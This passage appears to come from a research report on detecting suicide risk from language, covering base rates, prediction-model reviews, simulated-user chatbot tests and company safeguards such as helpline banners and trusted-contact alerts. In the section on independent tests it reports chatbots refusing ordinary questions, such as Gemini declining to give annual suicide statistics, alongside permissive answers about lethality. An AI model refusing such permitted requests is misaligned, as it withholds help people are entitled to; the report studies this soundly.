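Among a million users, such a marker would flag about 50,000, of whom about 116 would be true cases. A flagged user's probability of being a true case would be 0.23%, compared with 0.15% for all users. These results do not depend much on the assumptions. Efe and colleagues used a rank correlation, and a conversion designed for ranks gives almost the same difference. If only one in five users had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, the difference would be 0.28 and the ratio about 1.7.

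Absolutist words look like a better marker, since members of suicidal ideation forums differed from control members by about 0.95 standard deviations in their use of them. On the same assumptions, a cut-off that flagged 5% of control members would flag 24% of the suicidal ideation group, a ratio of about 5. The difference from members of depression forums was only 0.34 standard deviations, which lowers the ratio to about 1.9. A chatbot would often have to make this second comparison, because many of the people who tell it about their problems are distressed but not suicidal.

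Combining markers improves prediction, but only slowly. If *k* independent markers each separate the groups by 0.22 standard deviations, the best combined score separates them by 0.22 × √*k*. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, five such markers would give a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, and a ratio of 10 would take about 55 markers. Real markers usually add less than this because they overlap (someone who writes "I never" raises their pronoun, negation and absolutist-word scores at once). In their review of phone data, Kim and colleagues also conclude that the clinical value of linguistic markers depends on combining several features.

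### Prediction models built on health records

Researchers have been trying to predict suicide for decades, mostly without language data. *Suicide risk assessment* describes a widely cited meta-analysis of 365 studies that followed people over time. In it, Franklin and colleagues found that prediction had not improved in 50 years and that any single risk factor predicted attempts and deaths only marginally better than chance. The article fairly objects that no therapist would judge risk from one or two factors. In *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016) examined the high-risk and lower-risk categories used for psychiatric patients and also found no improvement over time.

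Machine learning models, which can combine thousands of factors, seemed to predict suicide deaths better than factors taken from theories of suicide. In *A direct comparison of theory-driven and machine learning prediction of suicide*, Schafer, Kennedy and colleagues pooled 124 studies published before May 2020. The theory-based factors had an odds ratio of 1.08 for predicting death, where 1 means no relation. Machine learning models had an odds ratio of 17 for death and 99 for attempts.

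A model with an odds ratio of 17 can still predict poorly. For example, a model with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% has an odds ratio of about 16, but it misses more than half of all cases, and when the outcome is rare, nearly all of its positive predictions are false.

Spittal and colleagues found those figures by pooling studies that followed groups of patients and predicted suicide. Their review covers 53 studies with 35 million records and examines two outcomes, suicide and hospital-treated self-harm, which includes self-injury without intent to die. Across the outcomes and study designs, sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, specificity from 91% to 95%, and the positive likelihood ratio from 6.5 to 9.9. At the studies' own base rates of 0.7% to 2.1% a year, the positive predictive value was 6% to 17%.

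The 82% comes from case-control studies, in which researchers choose people who have already self-harmed and compare them with people who have not. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, sensitivity for self-harm was only 46%. Case-control studies can also make the predictive value look far too high, because many use equal numbers of cases and controls. If a model had 82% sensitivity and 91% specificity, 90% of its flags would be correct in such a sample, but only 16% would be correct at a base rate of 2.1%.

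Spittal and colleagues also calculated what a given likelihood ratio would achieve in other populations over one year.

| Outcome and population | Base rate | Correct flags at a ratio of 10 | Correct flags at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
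| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

The last row is less useful to a hospital than it looks because it covers a full year, and the first days and weeks after discharge matter most. After people leave a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. If a model had a ratio of 20, twice what the pooled models achieved, 58% of its flags would be correct over the year but only 30% over the four weeks.

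The gap is much wider for a chatbot. A detector that flags adults as likely to attempt suicide within a week would need a likelihood ratio of about 5,800 to be right about half of those it flags.

This comparison is indirect because the models in the review mostly used health records, insurance claims and national registers. The few that analysed text used clinicians' notes. A chatbot usually lacks such records, but it may receive messages written within minutes of a crisis. The studies Spittal and colleagues reviewed cannot show how much that timing would improve prediction. They were also of poor quality, with only three of the 53 at low risk of bias.

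### Why most deaths occur among people rated low-risk

Imagine 100,000 people leaving psychiatric hospitals, of whom 500 will die by suicide within a year. A model with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% would divide them like this:

| | Rated high-risk | Rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,200 | 94,800 |
| Deaths | 225 | 275 |
| Risk of death within a year | 4.3% | 0.3% |

The model does separate the groups, since the risk is 15 times as high in the first as in the second. But the second group is so much larger that it contains most of the deaths. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because a 0.3% risk is low for each person, but among 94,800 people with that risk, about 275 will die.

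US veterans show the same pattern. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a program called REACH-VET to rank its patients by suicide risk from their health records. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) studied veterans who died by suicide after receiving VA care in 2017 or 2018. Patients ranked in the top 1% for risk accounted for about 10% of the deaths analyzed, ten times their share of patients, but patients in roughly the lowest three-quarters of the ranking accounted for 44%.

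Lowering the threshold puts more of the people who later die by suicide in the high-risk group, along with many who don't. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* compared four questionnaires used after self-harm. Eighteen people in the study died by suicide within six months. One scale had rated 12 of them low-risk, and another had rated 15 low-risk. A third had rated only two low-risk, but it had also put 89% of the survivors in its moderate or high categories. Its likelihood ratio was 1.00, so a higher rating did not help predict who would die.

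Clinicians' judgements have a similar record. The UK's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide, Homicide and Safety in Mental Health examines deaths among people who had contact with mental health services in the previous year. According to its *Annual report 2026* (2026), clinicians had judged the immediate risk to be low or absent at the last contact in 81% of these deaths between 2013 and 2023. Nearly half of the patients had been in contact with services in the week before they died.

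The report does not give clinicians' ratings of patients who survived, so the 81% does not prove that the judgements were worthless. If clinicians rated 95% of survivors at low or no risk, a higher rating was nearly four times as common among patients who died (19%) as among survivors (5%), though most of those who died were still rated at low or no risk.

Some of these patients may have hidden their thoughts, and others may have been at low risk when a clinician saw them but at high risk two days later. Treatment can also make risk ratings look less accurate than they were. If clinicians give extra care to people they consider high-risk and it prevents some deaths, people rated low-risk will make up a larger share of the remaining deaths.

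A low-risk rating is still correct for almost everyone who gets one, which makes it easy to overvalue. If 2.1% of patients harm themselves in a year, rating every patient low-risk would be correct for 97.9% of them. Spittal and colleagues report lower figures for self-harm, 90% and 96%, but these must be an error because their own likelihood ratios imply about 99%. They worry that risk assessment can be "falsely reassuring" and distract staff from basic care. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by treating an unflagged conversation as safe.

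### The case for prediction

A month after Spittal and colleagues' review, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They examined 167 models and 29 external validations, which test a model on people other than those used to build it. The median C index in these validations was 0.81. Much like the AUC, the C index measures how well a model ranks people by risk, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Models for heart disease and other medical conditions have comparable values, so the reviewers argue that blanket criticism of suicide prediction is "not evidence-based".

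They also ask for good calibration, which means that predicted risks match actual rates. For example, about 2% of people given a 2% risk should have the outcome. Five models were adequate on both counts. One was OxMIS, which estimates the one-year risk of suicide for people with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders. Its developers used data on 75,158 people in Sweden, and *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* tested it in a second country. The other four, by Simon and colleagues, predict suicide attempts and deaths within 90 days of a visit to a US clinic.

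The two reviews differ more in their standards for good performance than in their evidence. Spittal and colleagues also included a model by Simon and colleagues that predicts suicide deaths after mental health visits. It had a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 96%, but only 0.3% of its flags were followed by a suicide. A model can rank people well and give them accurate probabilities but still fail to identify who will die, because the probability is small for almost everyone. The C index does not show this limitation because it does not account for the base rate.

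Some caution about the five models is reasonable. The more hopeful review's senior author, Seena Fazel, helped develop OxMIS. The Simon models for deaths overestimated the risk two to four times in the patients they ranked highest, the ones a hospital would act on. Only 14 of the 167 models had any external validation, so the five come from a small group that researchers had thought worth testing again.

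OxSATS, a newer test from the same Oxford department, estimates the one-year risk of suicide after self-harm from 11 facts, including age, sex and earlier self-harm. In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) applied the model, which was built on Swedish data, to 16,130 people treated at a hospital in Oxford. The C index was 0.73, but the model predicted about 186 suicides within a year, and there were 106. Predicted and actual deaths matched after the researchers adjusted the model to the English data, but this was expected because they checked it on the same people they had used to adjust it.

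If OxSATS scores followed bell curves with equal spreads among those who died and those who survived, a cut-off that flagged 5% of the survivors would flag about 22% of those who died. About 3% of the people flagged would die within a year, compared with 0.7% of the whole group. Lagerberg and colleagues propose giving clinicians the probability itself, rather than a cut-off, as one part of a full assessment. That seems sensible, because clinicians are much less likely to misread "about 3%" than "high-risk".

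Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, report a pooled sensitivity of 80% for adolescent suicide attempts across models from 2018 to 2024. This is the most encouraging figure in these reviews, but also one of the least well supported. Only five of the 42 studies tested a model on outside data. Nine were cross-sectional and measured the predictors and the outcome at the same time, so they could not show that the predictors came before the outcome.

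### Whether text improves prediction

A few research groups have tested whether adding text to health record data improves predictions of who will die by suicide. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, 2026) matched veterans who had died by suicide with living patients at the same facility who had the same REACH-VET rank. The existing score therefore could not separate the two groups, so any AUC above 0.50 reflected new information from the text. The study used clinical notes from 5 to 30 days before the death.

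The model that combined two kinds of text analysis had an AUC of 0.61 in the high-risk tier, 0.66 in the moderate tier and 0.69 in the low tier. So text helped most where the existing score was least informative. But these values are modest, and at the cut-off used to calculate sensitivity, the low-tier model identified none of the patients who had died. A lower cut-off would have identified some of them, with more false alarms.

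The source of the improvement matters for the theories behind language markers. One analysis used ready-made lists of psychological words, like LIWC, and the other counted whatever words appeared in the notes. The psychological lists did worse in every tier, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.60. In the low tier, the word counts drew on terms such as "dementia", "chemotherapy" and "ICU". They had probably picked up serious illness, which is useful to know but has little to do with how a suicidal person writes. The notes were also written by clinicians, not patients.

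Levy and colleagues replaced the word counts with language models trained on medical text and reached an AUC of at most 0.64 from text alone. Adding other data from the records, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, raised the best AUC to 0.75. This was not independent confirmation, because the deaths came from the same VA records and several researchers worked on both studies. The language models were small, of an older type, and used without further training, so a current model might predict more accurately from the same notes.

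Text added very little where the health records were already informative. *Post-discharge suicide prediction among US veterans* used software to find social problems mentioned in the notes of almost three million veterans. Adding these problems raised the AUC for predicting suicide within 180 days of leaving hospital from 0.836 to 0.843. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* also found limited improvement, and suggests that coded diagnoses already reflected many of the effects of these problems.

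*Speech-based identification of suicide risk in patients with MDD* analysed what people with major depression said in interviews. A model that combined text features with a depression questionnaire identified who was at risk better than a model that used the questionnaire alone, and the better text-based models still worked on new recordings four weeks later. But the outcome was suicide risk as assessed at each interview, and the study did not test whether patients' words predicted a later attempt or death.

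None of these studies is a prospective test, in which researchers would score people's words as they write them, fix the threshold in advance and then wait to see who attempts suicide. Looking back is easier because researchers already know when the attempt happened. Seyedsalehi and colleagues criticise models that define the period of interest by counting back from an event, because nobody can apply them before the event has happened. The same problem affects studies that compare the two weeks before an attempt with calmer weeks. A working system would have no attempt date to count back from, so it would have to judge every fortnight for every user, and almost all of them would be opportunities for a false alarm.

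### When a ranking is worth having

Responding to a flag does more good than harm on average when the probability that the person is a true case exceeds *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*), where *B* is the benefit of the response to a true case and *H* is the harm to anyone else. If the benefit of showing a helpline number to someone who needs it is 1,000 times the annoyance to someone who doesn't, the threshold is about 0.1%. If an unneeded police visit does a fifth as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold is about 17%. Both ratios are invented, but they show why a detector whose flags are correct 2.3% of the time could be accurate enough for a helpline message and far too inaccurate for a police visit.

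Ranking users by risk is useful only if it changes who gets the response. Suppose a company shows a crisis line number to users whose risk is above 0.1%. With the detector that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, flagged users have a risk of 2.3% and unflagged users 0.03%, so only flagged users would see the number. With the "I" words marker, the risks are 0.23% and 0.15%. Both are above the threshold, so the company should show everyone the number, whether or not the marker flags them.

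Spittal and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals can offer treatment to everyone who comes in after self-harm, without first ranking them by risk. Several treatments reduce repeated self-harm, including cognitive behavioural therapy and safety planning. Clinical guidance in England also advises against using risk scores to decide who gets care. Seyedsalehi and colleagues set out the opposing argument that mental health services don't have enough staff to offer everything to everyone, so somebody has to choose, and at present they rely on clinical judgement alone.

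That argument is strongest when a response is harmless but scarce. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which a programme of active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the test used to select people had a sensitivity of at least 17% at a specificity of 95%. Cognitive behavioural therapy needed a sensitivity of at least 36%. The better health-record models meet both thresholds, but the "I" words marker, at 8%, meets neither. Dimambro and colleagues suggest gentler options for patients at lower risk, such as automated check-ins and peer support, for which false alarms would do little harm.

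Spittal and colleagues reply that a test with a sensitivity below 50% still misses most of the people who will harm themselves or die, many of whom could have benefited. This is a good reason not to withhold ordinary care from anyone with a low score, but a weaker reason not to use scores to decide who gets an extra phone call, if otherwise nobody would get one or staff would guess. There is still little evidence for that use, though. Of the 167 models that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed, only seven had an analysis of whether acting on the predictions would do more good than treating everyone or no one.

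Spittal and colleagues propose using AI instead to identify problems that can be addressed. Many of these are far more common than suicide attempts, so the base rate would be less of an obstacle. Someone who mentions heavy drinking, a break-up or sleepless nights already has a problem, and offering help with it doesn't require predicting whether they will attempt suicide.

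## Testing chatbots with simulated users

Tests on labelled text can show whether a chatbot recognises a suicidal message, but not how it replies or how its reply affects what the person writes next. Companies and researchers therefore also test chatbots' replies, mostly with simulated users, because an experiment on people in crisis could do serious harm.

### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is a single message with no history. In December 2025, Anthropic described a set of invented messages of three kinds: clear risk, harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research, and ambiguous cases such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. Single messages are easy to run in large numbers, and they can measure over-reaction as readily as missed risk. But they can't test whether a chatbot connects a remark about losing a job with a remark, 20 messages later, about being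 a burden.

In a scripted conversation, the tester writes all the user's messages in advance and sends them one at a time. The tester can spread indirect signs of risk over many messages, and every chatbot receives the same words. However, the messages can't be adapted to the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot asks about suicidal thoughts, the next message may ignore the question, so the test doesn't show how the chatbot would have responded to an honest answer.

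A language model playing the user can answer such a question. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, policy experts described a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model wrote the user's messages to fit. Of the four designs, this one is best for testing whether a chatbot can draw out something the user only hints at, but the simulated user may not behave as instructed.

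Testers can also give a new model an old conversation to continue. Anthropic used conversations shared through a feedback button, in which people expressed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The new model processes the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so testers can see whether it responds well after poor earlier replies. Unlike in the other designs, real people wrote the user's messages, including any hints and evasions. But people who send feedback may not be typical users, and they were replying to a different chatbot.

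### The VERA-MH validation

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source test from Spring Health, a mental health company. One language model plays the user, and another, the judge, rates the chatbot's behaviour. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) examined how well the judge's ratings matched those of clinicians.

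Clinicians wrote ten profiles of adult users. Each had one of four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate, and one of three levels of openness about it. Three language models played every profile against three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), which produced 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from. They considered whether the chatbot:

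- noticed possible risk
- asked about suicidal thoughts or safety when it needed to
- guided the user to human help
- kept the conversation supportive
- respected the limits of an AI

Clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour on each point as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, or having high potential for harm. They based the rating on its worst behaviour. They could also mark a point as not relevant, for example when the user showed no sign of risk.

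Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority view. The second figure may be higher because a majority view is steadier than one person's opinion, not because the judge is better than a clinician. When the researchers counted the judge as a fourth rater, alpha was 0.76.

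The clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm. The scoring rules partly explain this, since a different answer to one item can move a rating from the top to the bottom. The judge also missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that a majority of the clinicians rated as high potential for harm, depending on which model acted as judge.

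The chatbots' most common serious failure was not establishing whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. The judge found a high potential for harm for this reason in half of the 90 conversations. Asking directly matters a great deal when the signs are indirect, because a vague remark can mean many things and a question is the simplest way to find out which. In 11 conversations, the judge also marked the chatbot down for not giving a specific 24-hour crisis service.

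The simulated users were only partly convincing. Clinicians rated their realism at an average of 3.4 out of 5 for overall presentation and 2.9 for way of communicating, and some said the users repeated themselves. In one conversation, the model playing the user refused to play the role.

Openness was a bigger problem, as the clinicians' ratings of how open a user was matched the instructions in only 36.5% of cases. If the instructions used the three levels equally often, unrelated ratings would match a third of the time. Bentley and colleagues point out that 78% of the mismatches were by only one level, but chance alone would give about 73%. So there is little sign that telling a model to be guarded made it noticeably more guarded.

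The judge also agreed less with clinicians when the clinicians rated the user as less open, although these subgroups were small. So the scoring may be least reliable for the users whose risk is hardest to notice. All the researchers and clinicians worked for Spring Health, and outside clinicians might agree less. The company has since changed the simulation so that simulated users remember what they said earlier.

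### The companies' own scores

Anthropic's December 2025 results differ sharply by type of test. The table shows the share of appropriate responses from two models that were new at the time and an older one, Opus 4.1.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Longer conversations | Old conversations continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
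| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

All three models refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. Their single-message scores are nearly the same, but the best and worst scores differ by 30 points in longer conversations and 55 points in continued ones. A company that published only single-message scores could make a much weaker model look nearly as good as its successors.

In Anthropic's September 2026 card, Fable 5.1 scored 99.3% on single messages and 60% (±14 points) in longer conversations. Anthropic updates its tests between releases, so the lower score does not show a decline from the 86% of the year before. Four other recent Claude models in the same card scored between 54% and 69% in longer conversations, with margins of 9 to 14 points, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

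Models score lower on long tests than on short ones partly because a longer conversation gives them more chances to fail. In the 2026 test, a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. If a model answered 99.3% of messages appropriately and its errors were independent, it would get through 20 replies without an error about 87% of the time. A pass rate of 60% over 20 replies would correspond to 97.5% per reply. The rest of the gap must have another cause, such as harder material or the model's judgement becoming less strict as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's reviewers saw judgement become less strict in this way in several areas of testing.

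Failed conversations are not necessarily dangerous. The reviewers found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, or validated a user's fears about seeking help, but always in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. They also found that the model asked about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor and was better at distinguishing suicidal ideation from urges towards non-suicidal self-injury.

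These scores are for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own site, claude.ai, Fable 5.1's score in longer conversations rose from 60% to 94%, while refusals of harmless requests in this area rose from none to 0.45%. Anthropic had used the same remedy in June 2026, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. The remedy doesn't automatically protect people who use the model through another company's app, because that company writes its own instructions.

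OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, and the previous version in 77%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card Sensitive Conversations* reports that the same update raised the score only from 87% to 93% on a different set of conversations, about intent to self-harm. The measured improvement therefore depends heavily on which conversations a company chooses.

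Automated graders produced the 91%. OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge responses, and they found 52% fewer undesired answers on suicide and self-harm from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Across this and other mental health topics, the experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. This is lower agreement than the 0.77 among VERA-MH's clinicians, because that figure is corrected for chance and OpenAI's is not. Two people who each labeled half of all responses desirable at random would agree 50% of the time. Given how often the experts disagreed, the 91% measures how well the model follows OpenAI's definition of a good answer, which some clinicians would dispute.

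According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built its main safety tests around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. The error rates in these tests are therefore much higher than in ordinary use. This selection can also favour new models. If two models are equally good overall but have different weak spots, the newer one will do better on a test made from the older one's weak spots.

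The same card, from September 2026, describes a test focused on indirect signs. It uses conversations about self-harm or violence in which the user's intent typically can't be recognized from any single message but can be from the whole conversation. OpenAI reports significant gains on these tests, both with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI has also tested its safety summaries, which carry context from earlier chats, on deliberately difficult cases. The company says Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats, so the gains apparently did not come from treating every user as a risk.

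### Independent tests

Companies decide for themselves what counts as an appropriate answer. Saltz and Leibowicz report broad agreement that this is inadequate among participants at a March 2026 workshop, who included AI companies, clinicians and people with lived experience. They also summarise several 2025 tests by outsiders.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on mental health conversations with teenagers. The chatbots often missed symptoms that emerged gradually, apparently because they handled each message separately. They did better when a single message made the crisis explicit. The testers rated the risk of using chatbots for teenagers' mental health support as "unacceptable".

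This verdict is compatible with the companies' scores, although it sounds very different. The tests included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 78% in Anthropic's own longer conversations. An engineer may see failure in 22% of difficult conversations as good progress, while a child psychiatrist may find it intolerable. Common Sense Media also looked at psychiatric emergencies other than suicide.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, put questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that the chatbots were sometimes too cautious and sometimes too permissive. Gemini would not directly answer even a question about how many people die by suicide each year in the United States. ChatGPT made both kinds of error. It declined to recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, yet it directly answered some questions about lethality, as did Claude. Making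 such a chatbot more cautious with every question would correct its permissive answers but worsen its excessive caution.

Two other studies looked at what chatbots do after noticing a risk. Santos and colleagues compared six language models on behaviours that mental health professionals recommend, such as acknowledging the risk and offering specific resources. The models showed many of these behaviours, but few consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues found that one openly available model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite a person to keep talking as signs of suicide risk accumulated, which is the opposite of clinical advice. A chatbot that ends the conversation also misses later messages that might have clarified an indirect sign.

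Saltz and Leibowicz warn that such studies go out of date quickly. Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these tests, so the findings are more useful as a list of faults to test for than as a description of current chatbots.

### Plain speech, base rates and outcomes

VERA-MH offers little evidence for the common worry that simulated users describe their feelings more plainly than real people do. When clinicians' ratings of the simulated users' openness differed from the instructions, they were lower almost as often as higher. When their ratings of risk differed, 90% were lower, so the simulated users often seemed less at risk than the designers intended. However, Krishnan and colleagues' results do suggest that invented text is easier to classify, since the models they tested did better on sentences written for the test than on real Reddit posts.

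The tester also decides how common risk is among the simulated users. About 39% of the clinicians' ratings put VERA-MH's simulated users at high or imminent risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of real users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Including many high-risk users is a sensible way to study missed risk, because a random sample of 90 real users would probably include nobody who shows these signs.

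VERA-MH is nearly useless for measuring false alarms. Clinicians saw no risk in 14% of their ratings, or about a dozen conversations. Even if a chatbot raised no false alarm in 12 harmless conversations, its true rate could be as high as one in five. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. The companies' low refusal rates don't rule out false alarms, because a chatbot can answer a harmless question and still add an unneeded helpline number. VERA-MH scores a false alarm as suboptimal and a missed risk as potentially harmful. That is reasonable when an alarm leads to a helpline message, but not when it leads to a call to the police.

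Simulated users cannot be helped or hurt, so these tests measure whether a chatbot follows expert advice, not whether the advice works. A chatbot that offers a crisis line passes even if a real person would not have called it. Because a simulated user's level of risk is only an instruction to a language model, a good score is no evidence that the chatbot could judge a real person's state or predict an attempt. Bentley and colleagues recommend adding conversations with real users and more realistic base rates. They cite a 2026 audit of 20,000 real conversations that partly does this.

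### Whether the markers carry over to chatbots

Tests with simulated users also can't show whether pronouns or absolutist words are useful markers in conversations with a chatbot. When a language model writes the user's messages, the rate of "I" words reflects the model's habits and instructions. The real conversations that Anthropic reused are more suitable, but the company reports no clinical assessment of the users.

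The markers probably differ in conversations with chatbots. They already vary between settings where people write to other people, for example between private interviews and Instagram captions, or between German and Chinese text counselling. People also use chatbots for many tasks that have nothing to do with their feelings.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose "I" words make up 3% of what someone writes when asking for help with work, and 11% (roughly the rate in the German service) when writing about their own troubles. If personal messages grow from a tenth of this person's words to half, the overall rate nearly doubles, from 3.8% to 7%, even though the person writes about each subject the same way as before. The shift to personal matters may be worth noticing, but a chatbot can detect it directly from the content, without counting pronouns.

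Absolutist words are also hard to interpret in chatbot conversations because users often include them in instructions, such as "always use British spelling", "never add a summary" or "make it completely formal". A user who types these is being precise about a document and may have no tendency to all-or-nothing thinking. Users also paste in essays, emails and song lyrics that someone else wrote. A word counter would have to exclude all of this text to produce meaningful results, which would require a system that understands context.

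The phone study that followed adolescents up to a crisis recorded what they typed in every app. Researchers could use the same method to directly compare what a person writes to a chatbot with what they write to friends in the same week, alongside regular clinical assessments of suicidal thoughts. Without such evidence, a company has no sound basis for applying a threshold derived from forum posts to its users' chatbot messages.

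## Chatbots in use: company figures, audits and case records

Companies already act on what users write, without waiting for such evidence. Depending on the product, a message about suicide can bring up a helpline banner, make the chatbot more cautious in later conversations, or lead the company to alert a friend or parent.

### Helpline banners

Two separate systems can respond when someone writes about suicide on claude.ai. Anthropic has trained the chatbot to reply with compassion and to point people towards helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family. A classifier, which Anthropic describes as a small AI model, also scans active conversations for moments when further support might help. When it flags one, the user sees a banner with options to chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find services in their country. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains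 a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries.

The classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal ideation, so a novelist writing a suicide scene may see the banner too. Its task is therefore to detect suicidal content, the easiest of the three tasks, and the number of banners shown would be a poor guide to the number of users at risk. Flagging fiction is reasonable for a banner, because it distracts the novelist only briefly and some people write about their own despair through a character.

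Anthropic published this description in December 2025. It gives test scores for the chatbot's replies but not the classifier's sensitivity or precision, so outsiders cannot work out how many people in danger never see the banner.

Claude.ai is for adults only, and Anthropic's classifiers also flag users who mention being under 18. Staff then review the account and close it if it belongs to a minor. A teenager who mentions both their age and suicidal thoughts could therefore get a banner offering help and later lose access to the chatbot.

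ChatGPT also shows local helplines. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models, so a flag can change which model writes the next reply.

Both companies describe trained models that assess what a message or a whole conversation is about, and neither description mentions counting pronouns or absolutist words. Such a model might still use a high rate of "I" or "never", because training can pick up any pattern that helps the model match its labels. But these words correlate so weakly with suicidal thoughts that a company would probably gain little by counting them separately.

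### Notes that carry over to later conversations

A request can look harmless in one conversation and alarming to anyone who has read the previous one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's answer to this problem, which it calls safety summaries:

1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about something in a conversation that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation.
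2. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, separately from the features that personalise ChatGPT.
3. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern to which the note is relevant, ChatGPT takes it into account.
4. ChatGPT can then try to calm the situation, refuse to give dangerous details or suggest something safer.

Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note, how much earlier context to include and how long it should count.

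ChatGPT's notes on a user record facts the person has disclosed, not how they normally write. The notes therefore don't provide the baseline that research on language markers needs, and can't be used to detect a shift in tone. They might include something more useful, such as a mention of a past suicide attempt. A past attempt remains relevant for years, but OpenAI does not state how long it keeps the notes.

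OpenAI reports that safe responses about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%" in tests on long single conversations. In tests that ran across several conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The company gives no starting scores, but a score that rose by half without passing 100% must have started at 67% or lower, and one that rose by 39% must have started at 72% or lower. So before the update, ChatGPT gave an unsatisfactory response in at least a third of the long conversations and at least 28% of the cases that ran across several. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the score for long conversations started at 50% or lower. OpenAI designed the test cases to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

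OpenAI also had the notes assessed in more than 4,000 evaluations, in which they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average doesn't show how serious the errors were. If the scale starts at 1, two-thirds of the notes could have contained one trivial slip, or about one in six could have been entirely wrong and the rest perfect.

A mistake in a note can also affect later conversations. If a note attributed a fictional character's plans to the user, ChatGPT might respond too cautiously to harmless questions for as long as OpenAI kept the note. OpenAI's test of everyday chats is somewhat reassuring, because users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

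### Alerts to a friend or parent

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more intrusive response. Adults can choose someone, such as a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may alert if they seem to be in serious danger. The process works like this:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a seriously worrying way.
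3. ChatGPT shows the user a message explaining that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that there may be a serious safety concern, the contact receives a brief email, text message or notification in the app.

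The only reason given in the alert is that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way. The alert includes a request to check in and a link to advice on handling such a conversation, but no quotations from the chat. Users can remove their contact at any time, and contacts can withdraw.

Parents can receive similar alerts about a teenager whose account is linked to theirs, through the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025.

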